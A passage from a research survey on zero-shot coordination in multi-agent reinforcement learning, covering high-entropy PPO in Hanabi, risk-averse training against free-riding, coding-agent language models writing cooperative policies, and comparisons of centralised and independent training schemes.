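where $Q(a)$ is the return the agent expects from action $a$ with its partner still acting at random much of the time. A high $\alpha$ brings the probabilities closer together, but the action with the highest expected return still has the highest probability.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for the weight on entropy, above which training always converges to the same joint policy, whatever the starting point. Entropy has a single peak, at completely random play, so giving it enough weight leaves the problem with only one solution. That solution must respect every symmetry of the game, because if relabelling changed it, the relabelled policy would be a second solution.

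The theorem assumes that a policy has a separate parameter for every action in every possible history, and that training follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version also covered training with noisy updates of ordinary size, but the researchers found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew that part. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the result holds for neural networks.

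### Independent PPO in Hanabi

The clearest experimental support comes from Hanabi. The table shows scores for greedy agents with a standard memory network. The higher coefficient was 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five:

| Players | Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | Cross-play, coefficient 0.01 | Self-play, higher coefficient | Cross-play, higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
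| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous record of 24.30, held by a specialised successor to Off-Belief Learning. Forkel and colleagues had chosen 0.05 after testing a range of values, so they trained new agents for this comparison to avoid reporting a lucky set of agents.

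The size of the improvement with two players is less certain, because four agents trained at 0.01 scored 22.78 in cross-play, rather than 15.45, in another experiment with apparently the same settings. Variation of this kind is far too small to explain the improvements with more players.

The result also depends on $\lambda$, which controls how much the updates rely on the critic; a lower value makes them rely on it more. At an entropy coefficient of 0.05, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.8 left the self-play score at about 24.5 but reduced the cross-play score from 24.48 to 16.18. Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in the critic can favour one convention over another. An entropy coefficient that works with one set of training details may therefore fail with another.

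These agents never trained with a stored policy or an agent from another run. But higher entropy also makes their training data more varied, because partners that act more randomly lead each other into more kinds of situation. The Hanabi experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of a better objective from the effect of more varied data. The theorem isolates the effect of the objective because it assumes exact updates, which are not limited by missing data.

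### Where high entropy fails

Avoiding incompatible conventions does not guarantee a good policy. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 3 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. They earn 2 if both choose action 3, and nothing if their choices differ. Strangers would do best to choose action 3 and earn 2. But with high entropy, the players learn to prefer the first two actions equally. Even when they act greedily, they match only half the time and earn 1.5 on average. Other-Play would find the better solution because it scores each policy by its return with relabelled partners.

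In another example, Bob must name the animal that Alice sees. As in the Button Game, the reward is 10 points for a correct answer and minus 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, give up some points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. The light's meaning is an arbitrary convention. If showing the animal loses 3 points, agents trained with enough entropy learn to show it and earn 7 with any partner.

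If showing the animal reduces the reward by 8, it is still the best policy with a stranger, since it earns 2. But during high-entropy training, Bob sometimes names the wrong animal even after seeing it, so Alice learns to end the game instead. With less entropy, the agents go back to using the light. None of the entropy coefficients tested led them to the best policy for strangers.

Something similar seems to happen in Yokai, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively.

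In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues reported further tests of high-entropy PPO in three games:

- In a foraging game, several coefficients brought the two scores close together, but the self-play score was always higher.
- In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, the coefficient with the best self-play score, 208.6, had a cross-play score of only 120.6. Cross-play caught up only after self-play scores had fallen substantially.
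- In a card-matching game, no coefficient up to 100,000 raised cross-play above chance.

Benintendi and colleagues were testing a competing method, and their networks differed from those of Forkel and colleagues, which may have affected the results. Still, high entropy improved both scores in foraging, so the tests are mainly evidence against the claim that raising the coefficient reliably closes the gap.

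### When players need a signal

The card-matching game shows why removing conventions is sometimes not enough. Two players must pick the same card out of five, and the colours and positions are interchangeable. They have seven steps to deliberate before each chooses privately. Other-Play stops them from relying on a convention such as always picking the green card, but gives them no other way to agree. Its agents' scores stayed at chance level even with their own training partners.

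Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, adds a signal that agents can use during the episode. Their agents process images with an attention map, a set of weights showing which parts of the image most influence the network. Each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step, and training also encourages it to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to next. If one agent starts to focus on a card, the other can follow, and both can then choose it.

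MATE agents matched in 87% of games with their own partners and 82% with strangers. Their match rate with strangers fell to chance when the researchers removed Other-Play, the shared maps or the extra training. Without Other-Play, agents matched every time with their own partners because they went back to private conventions.

The comparison is uneven because the other methods gave agents no information about what their partner was doing during the seven steps. Without that information, training with more partners could not have helped either. The method also requires a partner that shares a compatible attention map, and Benintendi and colleagues have not yet tested it with people.

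In the other two games, agents could observe some of their partner's behaviour without the maps. MATE had the highest cross-play score in both, but its lead in Demo Cook was small. It scored 132.2 there, compared with 125.3 for high-entropy PPO and 116.8 for Other-Play.

### Leaving the work to a partner

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, identify a different problem, free-riding, in which an agent leaves most of the work to its partner. An agent can do well this way in the games they analyse because each player's return is a shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort.

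Suppose two players can each work or stay idle. Both receive 1 if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. If the partner works 90% of the time, a player earns 0.9 on average by staying idle and 0.6 by working. One player can therefore learn to work while the other learns to rely on it. If two players that learned to stay idle are later paired, neither works and both earn nothing.

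Qu and colleagues change the objective so that each player also prepares for a less helpful partner. If $x_i$ is the player's own policy and $x_{-i}$ is its partner's, the player maximises

$$U_i^\tau(x_i,x_{-i}) = \min_p\left[U_i(x_i,p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{KL}(p,x_{-i})\right].$$

Here $U_i$ is the ordinary expected return and $p$ is an imagined partner that tries to minimise that return. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p$ departs from the real partner's policy. When $\tau$ is small, even a slight departure adds a large penalty, so the player plans for almost exactly the partner it has. With a larger $\tau$, it prepares for worse partners. Qu and colleagues call this strategic risk aversion, because the risk comes from other players' choices rather than chance events in the environment.

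For the idle player in the example, the minimum works out as

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\log\big(0.9e^{-\tau}+0.1\big).$$

Working is worth 0.6 at any $\tau$, because a player that works gets the reward whatever its partner does. At $\tau=1$, staying idle is worth 0.84, so it still looks better than working. At $\tau=5$, the value of staying idle falls to 0.45, so the more cautious player works.

Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-player symmetric games with finitely many actions. Once $\tau$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, where $C$ depends on the game and the amount of randomness in play, the two players' expected costs at equilibrium cannot differ by more than $\delta$. This rules out very unequal effort, but it still allows both players to do nothing, since their costs are then equal.

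A second theorem concerns the total amount of effort, in a class of games with quadratic rewards and costs. One example has two robots pushing an object towards a target one unit away. The shared reward is $-\frac{1}{2}(a_1+a_2-1)^2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the robots' forces, and each robot pays a cost of $\frac{1}{2}a_i^2$. At the ordinary equilibrium, each robot pushes with a force of $1/3$, because it ignores the benefit of its effort to the other. With entropy weight $\epsilon$, the average force becomes

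$$\frac{1}{3-\tau\epsilon/2}.$$

For $\epsilon=1$ and $\tau=1$, this is 0.4, which is also the force that gives both robots the highest return if they share the work equally. A higher $\tau$ makes them push harder than is best for their return. In this game, preparing for a worse partner can therefore improve results even with their usual partner.

### Training with a worse partner

The formula would be expensive to use directly, because the program would have to search for the worst partner before every update. Qu and colleagues' algorithm, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), trains that partner alongside the agent:

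1. Each agent gets an adversary, a second policy that takes its partner's place during training.
2. The agent and its adversary play together. PPO updates the agent to increase its return and the adversary to reduce it.
3. The adversary also incurs a penalty for departing from the real partner's current policy. A larger $\tau$ makes this penalty smaller.
4. The real partner trains in the same way with its own adversary, so the policies that the adversaries must stay close to keep changing.

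This takes about twice as long as independent PPO with the same number of training steps. When the agents are interchangeable, they can share one policy and one adversary to reduce training time.

The main test was a small grid game based on *Overcooked*. Two agents shared a reward for collecting onions and putting them in a pot, but each received a separate penalty for its own movements and collisions. In all 30 runs of independent PPO, one agent learned to avoid moving while the other did the work. With SRPO, both agents contributed, earned more with their own partners and did about as well with partners they hadn't trained with.

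In Tag, where two agents chase a third, SRPO lowered the training score slightly but made the chasers more reliable with new partners and against a new runner. In a warehouse game, robots trained with SRPO in groups of four still worked well in groups of ten, while those trained with independent PPO did worse as collisions became more common.

Increasing entropy alone did not produce reliable cooperation with strangers in the grid game or Tag. SRPO also had a smaller gap than independent PPO in a reduced version of Hanabi, but both methods used an entropy coefficient of only 0.001. Forkel and colleagues needed 0.05 in the full game, so this comparison does not show that SRPO beats high-entropy training in Hanabi.

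Free-riding is also a less likely explanation for failures in ordinary Hanabi, where players share all rewards and none is penalised for their own effort. It matters most in tasks where an agent's effort can lower its own reward, for example by using energy or risking a collision.

### Whether varied partners prevent free-riding

Qu and colleagues also tried fictitious co-play in the grid game. Its pool contained three versions from each of ten self-play runs, but the final agent still learned to free-ride. They attribute this to self-play producing similar partners in every run. They trained the final agent for as many steps as a single SRPO run, and longer training or a different pool might have worked better.

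More data would reduce free-riding if it included partners that sometimes stop working, but adding more partners that reliably do the job would make free-riding even more attractive. SRPO supplies less helpful partners through its adversaries, so it changes the training data as well as the objective, as Other-Play does. Without an experiment that varies only one of the two, SRPO's success does not show that the objective alone was at fault.

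### Debates between language models

Qu and colleagues also applied SRPO to small language models that solved school mathematics problems in pairs. Each model first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading both models' latest reasoning. During training, the adversary tried to mislead its partner. The table shows how often both models ended with the correct answer when the researchers paired models that had not trained together. The sizes are in billions of parameters:

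| Model sizes | Independent PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |

When only one model was right at first, SRPO pairs were more likely to end with both models right and less likely to end with both wrong. The trained models also did 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points better with a partner that came from another model family and had not been trained for the task.

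This test is more about being misled than about avoiding effort. It suggests that training with a worse partner can make language models more robust too. But Qu and colleagues trained each model only once with each method, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

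## The case that general-purpose models already cope with strangers

The explanations so far concern agents that learn a game from scratch and know only what their training episodes contain. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen already knows that an onion next to a pot probably belongs in the soup, and that two people can't squeeze through a narrow gap at once. Another view is that agents fail with strangers because they lack this general competence, and that enough of it could replace training with a wide range of partners.

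Researchers can test this idea with large language models, because these models learn a great deal from text before they see the game. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues published strong evidence for it in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026).

### Writing a policy as code

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing and running programs. In each run of the experiment:

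1. The model receives the rules of the game and a place to test programs. It has no internet access and can't read the simulator's source code.
2. It writes a program that chooses each player's actions from that player's own observations and memory.
3. The program plays with itself, and the model uses the results to revise it.
4. Within two hours, the model selects the version it expects to do best with independently written partners, although it has no way to measure this.
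5. The researchers pair the program with programs from other runs. The language model takes no part in these games.

Every run started in a fresh session with differently worded instructions, and each model wrote six policies per game. The table shows average scores in the OvercookedV2 kitchens, where only one player knows the recipe. The second column gives the highest cross-play score of any method that trains agents from scratch.

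| Kitchen | Best trained method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra, self-play | GPT-6 Astra, cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1, self-play | Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
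| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

In the wide Test-Time Protocol kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with strangers. Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 231 with their own partners and 218 with strangers.

Policies that work with strangers sometimes score lower. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, ordinary self-play scores 154 with familiar partners, against 134 for Fable. Fable's written policies lose 5 points each time they press the recipe button, while self-play agents can avoid this penalty by using a private signal.

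In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, the programs work out a signal as they play. One Fable policy compares 17 hypotheses about what its partner's position and direction mean, including that they mean nothing, and updates them around each delivery. One Astra policy places a marker on a counter, checks which ingredient the cook adds, and reuses the markers that worked.

The other main test was Yokai, in which two players inspect and move hidden cards until each colour forms a connected group. In the easiest version, independent PPO scored 7.5 in self-play but 1.6 in cross-play, and the best trained method reached 4.8 in cross-play. Astra scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 in cross-play. In two harder versions, the trained methods scored close to zero even with their own partners, while Astra and Fable scored between 6.5 and 8.0 with strangers. These results show a large difference in ability to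 play the game, but they are little evidence about coping with strangers, because the trained agents' scores with their own partners were already too low to fall much further.

### Invented partners and a different objective

The official feedback came only from self-play, but in some runs the models also tested their policies in other ways. Chirra and colleagues made the models keep a log, and one Fable log describes several partners that the model wrote for itself. Some of these partners read signals differently, and others moved at half speed. After one of these tests, the model added a rule for switching signals when the cook seems confused.

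These are also varied training partners, but the model invented them rather than training them. Broad knowledge may therefore help partly by supplying the variety that self-play lacks. The experiments do not measure how much the invented partners contributed.

The instructions also mattered. When told to maximise only the self-play score, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. A model that can write a policy that works with strangers can also write a highly specialised one, so general ability does not remove the problem with the training objective.

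### Checking for memorised kitchens

The models' training data may have included descriptions of OvercookedV2. Chirra and colleagues tested for this by asking four models to name the six kitchens, describe their coordination problems and draw their layouts. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the kitchens or describe any of the problems. Fable named all six, but no model drew a layout exactly. Astra's policies did about as well with strangers as Fable's, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. However, a model may have been trained on material that it cannot recall on request.

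They also designed two new kitchens:

| Kitchen | Policy | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Grid | Independent PPO | 90 | 31 |
| Block Grid | GPT-6 Astra | 74 | 66 |
| Block Grid | Claude Fable 5.1 | 76 | 64 |
| Pipeline Cook | Independent PPO | 80 | 36 |
| Pipeline Cook | GPT-6 Astra | 81 | 77 |
| Pipeline Cook | Claude Fable 5.1 | 80 | 75 |

In Block Grid, PPO played better than either model with its own partners but lost about two thirds of its score with strangers. Greater skill at the game therefore can't explain why the models did better with strangers.

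### Hanabi and the hybrid method

In two-player Hanabi, the written policies do worse than the best trained ones. The table includes both bots trained on records of human games and a bot that Hanabi players wrote to follow a published set of human conventions as outside partners.

| Policy | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
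| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, using Astra's policy | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Chirra and colleagues suspect that code struggles to keep track of everything a long game implies about the hidden cards, which a neural network with memory can learn from billions of steps. Their hybrid combines the two. It trains a network by high-entropy PPO in self-play, and minimises

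$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{code}} \mid h)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SP}}$ is the ordinary self-play loss, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the action that the written policy would choose after history $h$, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The second term rewards the network for agreeing with the written policy, which had received the human conventions as text.

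The hybrid scored 21.97 with the convention bot, more than the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. High-entropy PPO without this guidance scored 4.41. Both trained in self-play without a partner pool, so the unguided agents did worse with this bot because they didn't know its convention. A partner pool could have taught them the convention only if it included players using something close to it. With four or five players, the hybrid no longer scored higher with the bot than the written policy did alone.

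### Why older models did worse

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, reached a much less favourable conclusion, mostly with older models. They used nine small games, including a version of the animal game from the previous section. Showing Bob the animal costs 5 points in this version, so the pair can earn a safe 5 without relying on the light. Each model wrote its policy in a single pass, without testing it:

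| Model | Self-play | With another run of the same model | With other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of runs per model, but the last column is well below the safe 5 points for every model. Many policies relied on an order that seemed natural. Some matched "cat" with "on" because each came first in its pair. Others treated the light as a binary digit, so "off" meant zero and therefore "cat".

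Newer models account for much of the improvement since then. When Chirra and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra write its policies in a single pass too, it still beat the best trained method in nine of ten game settings. Revision also raised the policies' average cross-play score above that of the first drafts in all 30 combinations of three models and ten settings, and the revised policies beat single-pass policies in 25 of them.

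The instructions may also explain some of the difference. Chirra and colleagues warned the models against private conventions that work only when both players use the same policy. Hayler and colleagues added a similar rule to their usual instructions. In the animal game, it raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46, but it did little for written policies in most of the other games.

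The games also differ in that OvercookedV2 gives players time to watch each other and correct mistakes, while the animal game allows one signal and one guess. Newer models do not reliably solve the animal game. When Hayler and colleagues had models choose Alice's move directly, GPT-5.2 showed Bob the animal about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6% to 11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% to 74% as its reasoning effort increased. Yet the policies GPT-5.6 Sol wrote scored between 129 and 202 with strangers in OvercookedV2, so success there does not mean a model will recognise when no convention exists.

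### Whether runs of one model are strangers

Separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 start from the same trained network, unlike PPO runs with different random seeds, so they share everything it has learned about kitchens, signals and other people. Their agreement may come more from this shared knowledge than from any skill at dealing with strangers.

Same-model tests can be misleading. In the animal game, Gemini 3 Pro's policies scored a perfect 10 with each other but lost points with other models, so anyone who had tested Gemini only with itself would have concluded that it coordinated perfectly.

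A common prior can also produce real coordination. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, the players hold cards numbered 1 and 2 and need a signal for each. Models from different companies almost always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 points out of 10. A safe strategy that ignores the labels would score 8. Game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that competent models may still fail to coordinate if different choices are obvious to each. Hayler and colleagues found such a difference with two levers, one worth 1.01 and the other worth 1 but marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the lever worth more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

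Sharing a prior can even hurt in games where players need to take different roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of a model tend to make the same choice in these games, because they have no basis for deciding which copy should give way.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, the pairings across model families are more informative than the same-model scores, because a habit peculiar to one model cannot explain high scores between different models. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting tested, policies from different models scored higher together than the best trained method did in cross-play. Astra with Fable was the strongest combination, though some pairs did worse than either model's policies did in same-model pairings.

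A prior common to all the models could still explain why they seem to cope with strangers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models and found close similarities between different model families' answers to open-ended questions. According to *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from different families generally resemble each other more than different people's answers do. These studies measured answers rather than play, but they suggest that Astra and Fable are less independent than one might expect of models from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated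 Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also cautions that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

The Hanabi convention bot is a better test because no language model wrote its policy during the experiment. Fable scored 14.87 with the bot without being given its conventions, almost three times the best trained baseline's score. But the conventions are on the public internet, and the four models that Chirra and colleagues questioned earned 83% to 89% of the available points for recalling them. The prior probably helped because it included the habits of this kind of stranger. A partner with undocumented habits would be harder. In the Fable log mentioned earlier, the policy still could not work with a partner that signals by the number of markers, even after revision.

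These results show that an agent can cope with many strangers without first playing with a large pool of partners, but they do not show that narrow data is harmless to an agent trained from scratch. A language model's training text describes vast numbers of people dealing with one another, so it is not narrow in the way self-play data is. Chirra and colleagues also caution that their results, which come from simulated games without human players, are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

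### Partners that adapt or want something else

Prior knowledge seems to help less when the partner is adapting too. In *NestRL* (2026), a GPT-6.1 agent with no training on the task succeeded in every game with partners that did not adapt. With adaptive partners that had different abilities, its success rate fell to 33%, because the agent sometimes chose a recipe its partner could not follow. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which agents keep following an old plan long after a teammate has visibly changed its own.

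All the games that Chirra and colleagues used also give both players the same reward. In OvercookedV2, delivering the right soup always rewards both cooks, so an agent paired with a stranger only has to find a compatible way of doing it. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues describe a contest in which each agent had its own interests but could gain by cooperating. The agents talked and acted in simulated situations such as haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising workers.

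As in Melting Pot, the contest had resident and visitor scenarios, and the final scenarios were new to the entrants. Teams submitted only the code around the language model, which handled things like memory and the information passed to the model, so they could not bring a stronger model. Some entries did moderately well in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

The contest took place in 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The problem it tested still differs from the one in OvercookedV2, because a well-written plan does not make an unwilling partner cooperate. Greater capability alone may not solve that problem. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) had ten copies of a model work on shared tasks and found no correlation between general capability and the number of tasks completed ($R^2 = 0.025$), though it tested only eight models,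 all now old.

### Language models trained together

Developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning in groups, which could bring back the problem of narrow partners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models together in games where selfish play can leave everyone worse off. The models started out cooperative, but standard training made them opportunistic. Because they could exploit even advanced models from outside the training group, they had not simply overfitted to one partner. Joint training can therefore overwrite a model's initial tendency to cooperate, but an algorithm that accounts for how the other agent learns trained the models to cooperate and resist exploitation.

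*TeamTR* (2026) comes closer to measuring dependence on particular partners. It trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then replaced the smallest with the newer and larger Qwen3-8B. Performance on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, immediately dropped by 18%, then gradually recovered with further training. The drop largely disappeared if Qwen3-8B was first trained on 500 examples until its output was close enough to the output expected in the team.

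Replacing one member of the *TeamTR* team with a stronger model made the team worse, which suggests that the other two relied on their old partner's way of working. Qu and colleagues' debate experiments support this reading, since training with a misleading partner improved results with unfamiliar partners. But the newcomer in *TeamTR* had not trained with any team, so the drop could also have happened because it was unfamiliar with how such teams exchange messages. Swapping models between teams trained separately on the same task would remove this difference, because every newcomer would have trained in a team.

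*Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) describes a dilemma for developers. A model trained against a fixed partner learns to act on its own, and real cooperation emerges only when all the models train together. But joint training assumes that the team will stay the same, while agents on a network often belong to different owners and will have to work with partners they never trained with.

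## Whether the shared pace or the training scheme is to blame

Most agents that learn a game from scratch learn at the same pace as their partners. The shared pace is therefore present in most failures with strangers, whatever causes them. The argument in *RPM* combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Independent learning and CTDE leave agents equally unprepared for strangers.
- Learning at the same pace narrows the data.
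- Narrow data cause the failures.

One claim can be true without the others. For example, the two schemes could fail equally because both train agents to maximise the self-play score, and the data could be narrow for reasons unrelated to pace.

### Comparing the two training schemes

The standard methods in *RPM*, MAPPO and MAA2C, both have centralised critics, so comparing them cannot show how independent learners fare.

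Matiisen, Labash and colleagues had already found, in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), that CTDE agents can depend heavily on their training partners. They used MADDPG to train three agents to cover three landmarks, one each, and the agents came to favour particular landmarks. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the successful episodes, while agent 1 took landmark 1 and agent 2 took landmark 2 about three quarters of the time.

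The researchers then put each agent with two "Sheldon" agents, which always go to a fixed landmark. This left one landmark free. The table shows how often the three agents covered all the landmarks in that run:

| Free landmark | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

With its training partners, the team succeeded in 48% of episodes. Each agent did better with two unfamiliar partners, as long as they left its preferred landmark free. The agents failed when they had to go to a landmark that their training partners had always covered. The problem was therefore a task they had hardly practised, rather than unfamiliar partners in themselves. The centralised critic did not prevent this, but all the agents in the study learned with versions of MADDPG, so the results cannot show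 whether independent learners would have done better.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Centralized Critics in Collaborative Environments* (Mija, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared PPO with and without a centralised critic in three *Overcooked* kitchens. Mija trained agents under each scheme and then paired them with a model that imitated human play. Both kinds of agent scored considerably lower with this model than with their own partners, and the two kinds differed little. The agents trained with a centralised critic did slightly better in the two kitchens where players easily collide and slightly worse in the one where each can work alone. The main benefit of the centralised critic was that agents learned about twice as fast.

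The comparison has some weaknesses. Mija used three seeds per kitchen, and the two methods had different networks. The human model was also a mediocre player, so part of the drop came from its lack of skill rather than its unfamiliar habits.

For *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) needed a varied set of teammates for StarCraft battles and simple movement games. They trained teams with two independent methods (independent Q-learning and IPPO) and three CTDE methods (VDN, QMIX and MAPPO). When they checked how well the teams mixed, they found incompatible conventions between methods and between runs of the same method. Incompatible conventions therefore arise under both training schemes, although the check was not meant to rank the schemes.

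Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, tested the effect of swapping partners in a small game where two predators chase two prey on a grid. Under independent Q-learning, each predator keeps a table of values for its own five actions, while under central Q-learning the pair shares one table for all 25 joint actions. The researchers predicted in advance that independent predators would depend more on their usual partner. They measured this dependence by how much longer a capture took when that partner was replaced with a predator from another run or one that moved at random. The results did not support the prediction.

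This is only weak evidence that the schemes are equal. A predator can catch prey alone in this game, so a pair has little teamwork for a stranger to disrupt. On the smaller grid, trained predators gained from hunting together in only two of 24 combinations of method and condition. The test was also strict, because an effect counted only if it went the same way in at least eight of ten seeds.

In the same study, independent learners caught prey faster than central learners in five of six settings on the larger grid. In the usual code, when several actions have equal value, independent learners choose the first on the list, while central learners choose at random. Once both chose at random, central learners were faster in five of the six settings. Any slight advantage for one training scheme, such as the ones Mija found, could have a similarly trivial cause.

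These studies give no good reason to think that a centralised critic makes agents much better or worse with unfamiliar partners. But similar failures under both schemes do not show that the shared pace of learning is the cause, because the schemes have other things in common, including the same objective and few partners.

### Letting agents learn at different speeds

Some researchers have changed the pace for other reasons. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to make learning more stable. They give an example in which three agents each make a noisy measurement of the same number and multiply it by a factor $K_i$. The average of the three results is the team's estimate. The best factor for agent $i$, given the other two, works out as

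$$K_i = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\text{sum of the other two factors}).$$

If all three agents' factors start at 0 and update together, they jump to 2, then to about −0.67, then to 2.89. The swings keep growing because each agent corrects for the others' old factors without allowing for their corrections. If the agents take turns, the factors settle at about 0.86.

Taking turns to learn is slow, so "multi-timescale" learning lets one agent learn quickly while the rest learn slowly, then rotates the fast role. Across 12 cooperative tasks, it raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.534 to 0.599 for independent PPO and from 0.363 to 0.404 for independent Q-learning.

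Nekoei and colleagues tested the agents only in teams that had trained together, so we can't tell from the improved scores whether an uneven pace makes agents less dependent on their partners. The method could increase that dependence, since it is meant to make partners change less while an agent adapts to them. The rotation also keeps any agent from staying ahead for long, unless the turns are long.

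Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) came closer to changing the pace alone in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*. In their game, a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener has to name the object's properties. Speakers and listeners meet in random pairs. After each game, every player updates its network with a fixed probability, so the researchers could slow a player's learning without changing whom it met.

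In the first experiments, which used two speakers and two listeners, an uneven pace helped or harmed depending on which side learned faster. When the speakers learned faster, they used more similar messages, and the listeners did better with objects they had never seen. When the listeners learned faster, the languages got worse. Changing everyone's speed together had little effect.

The researchers also varied the size of the group. Larger groups developed better languages when learning speeds were randomly assigned, but not when they were equal. This is the closest these results come to supporting the pace claim. However, the tests used unfamiliar objects, not unfamiliar partners. Speakers in one group may agree on a language that a listener from another group cannot understand.

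### A test of pace that included strangers

Cui and colleagues changed the timing of training and measured how well agents played with unfamiliar partners. They trained five levels of Hanabi agents using k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns to play with the one a level below. In one version, each level trained for 24 hours and then stopped learning before the next began. In the other, all levels trained together for 24 hours, so each agent and its partner improved at the same time.

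The table shows how the level-5 agent did with the level-4 agent from its own run and with level-4 agents from other runs. The last column is the share of games with agents from other runs in which the team lost all its lives, and therefore all its points.

| Training | Own level-4 partner | Level-4 strangers | Loss | Games lost with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level at a time | 22.77 | 17.04 | 5.73 | 19.8% |
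| All levels together | 23.47 | 23.16 | 0.31 | 0.6% |

The agents that learned alongside their partners did far better with unfamiliar partners. They also scored higher with a bot trained on human games, averaging 15.86 points against 13.03. If a shared pace were the main problem, one would expect them to have done worse.

The earlier example with ten skill levels helps explain the result. An agent that trains with a finished partner covers ten of the 100 pairings, because it meets that partner at each of the ten stages of its own learning. An agent that keeps pace with its partner also covers ten, but it meets ten versions of the partner instead of one. Cui and colleagues point out that the early versions act more randomly, so the learner encounters more situations and finds it harder to read private meanings into its partner's moves.

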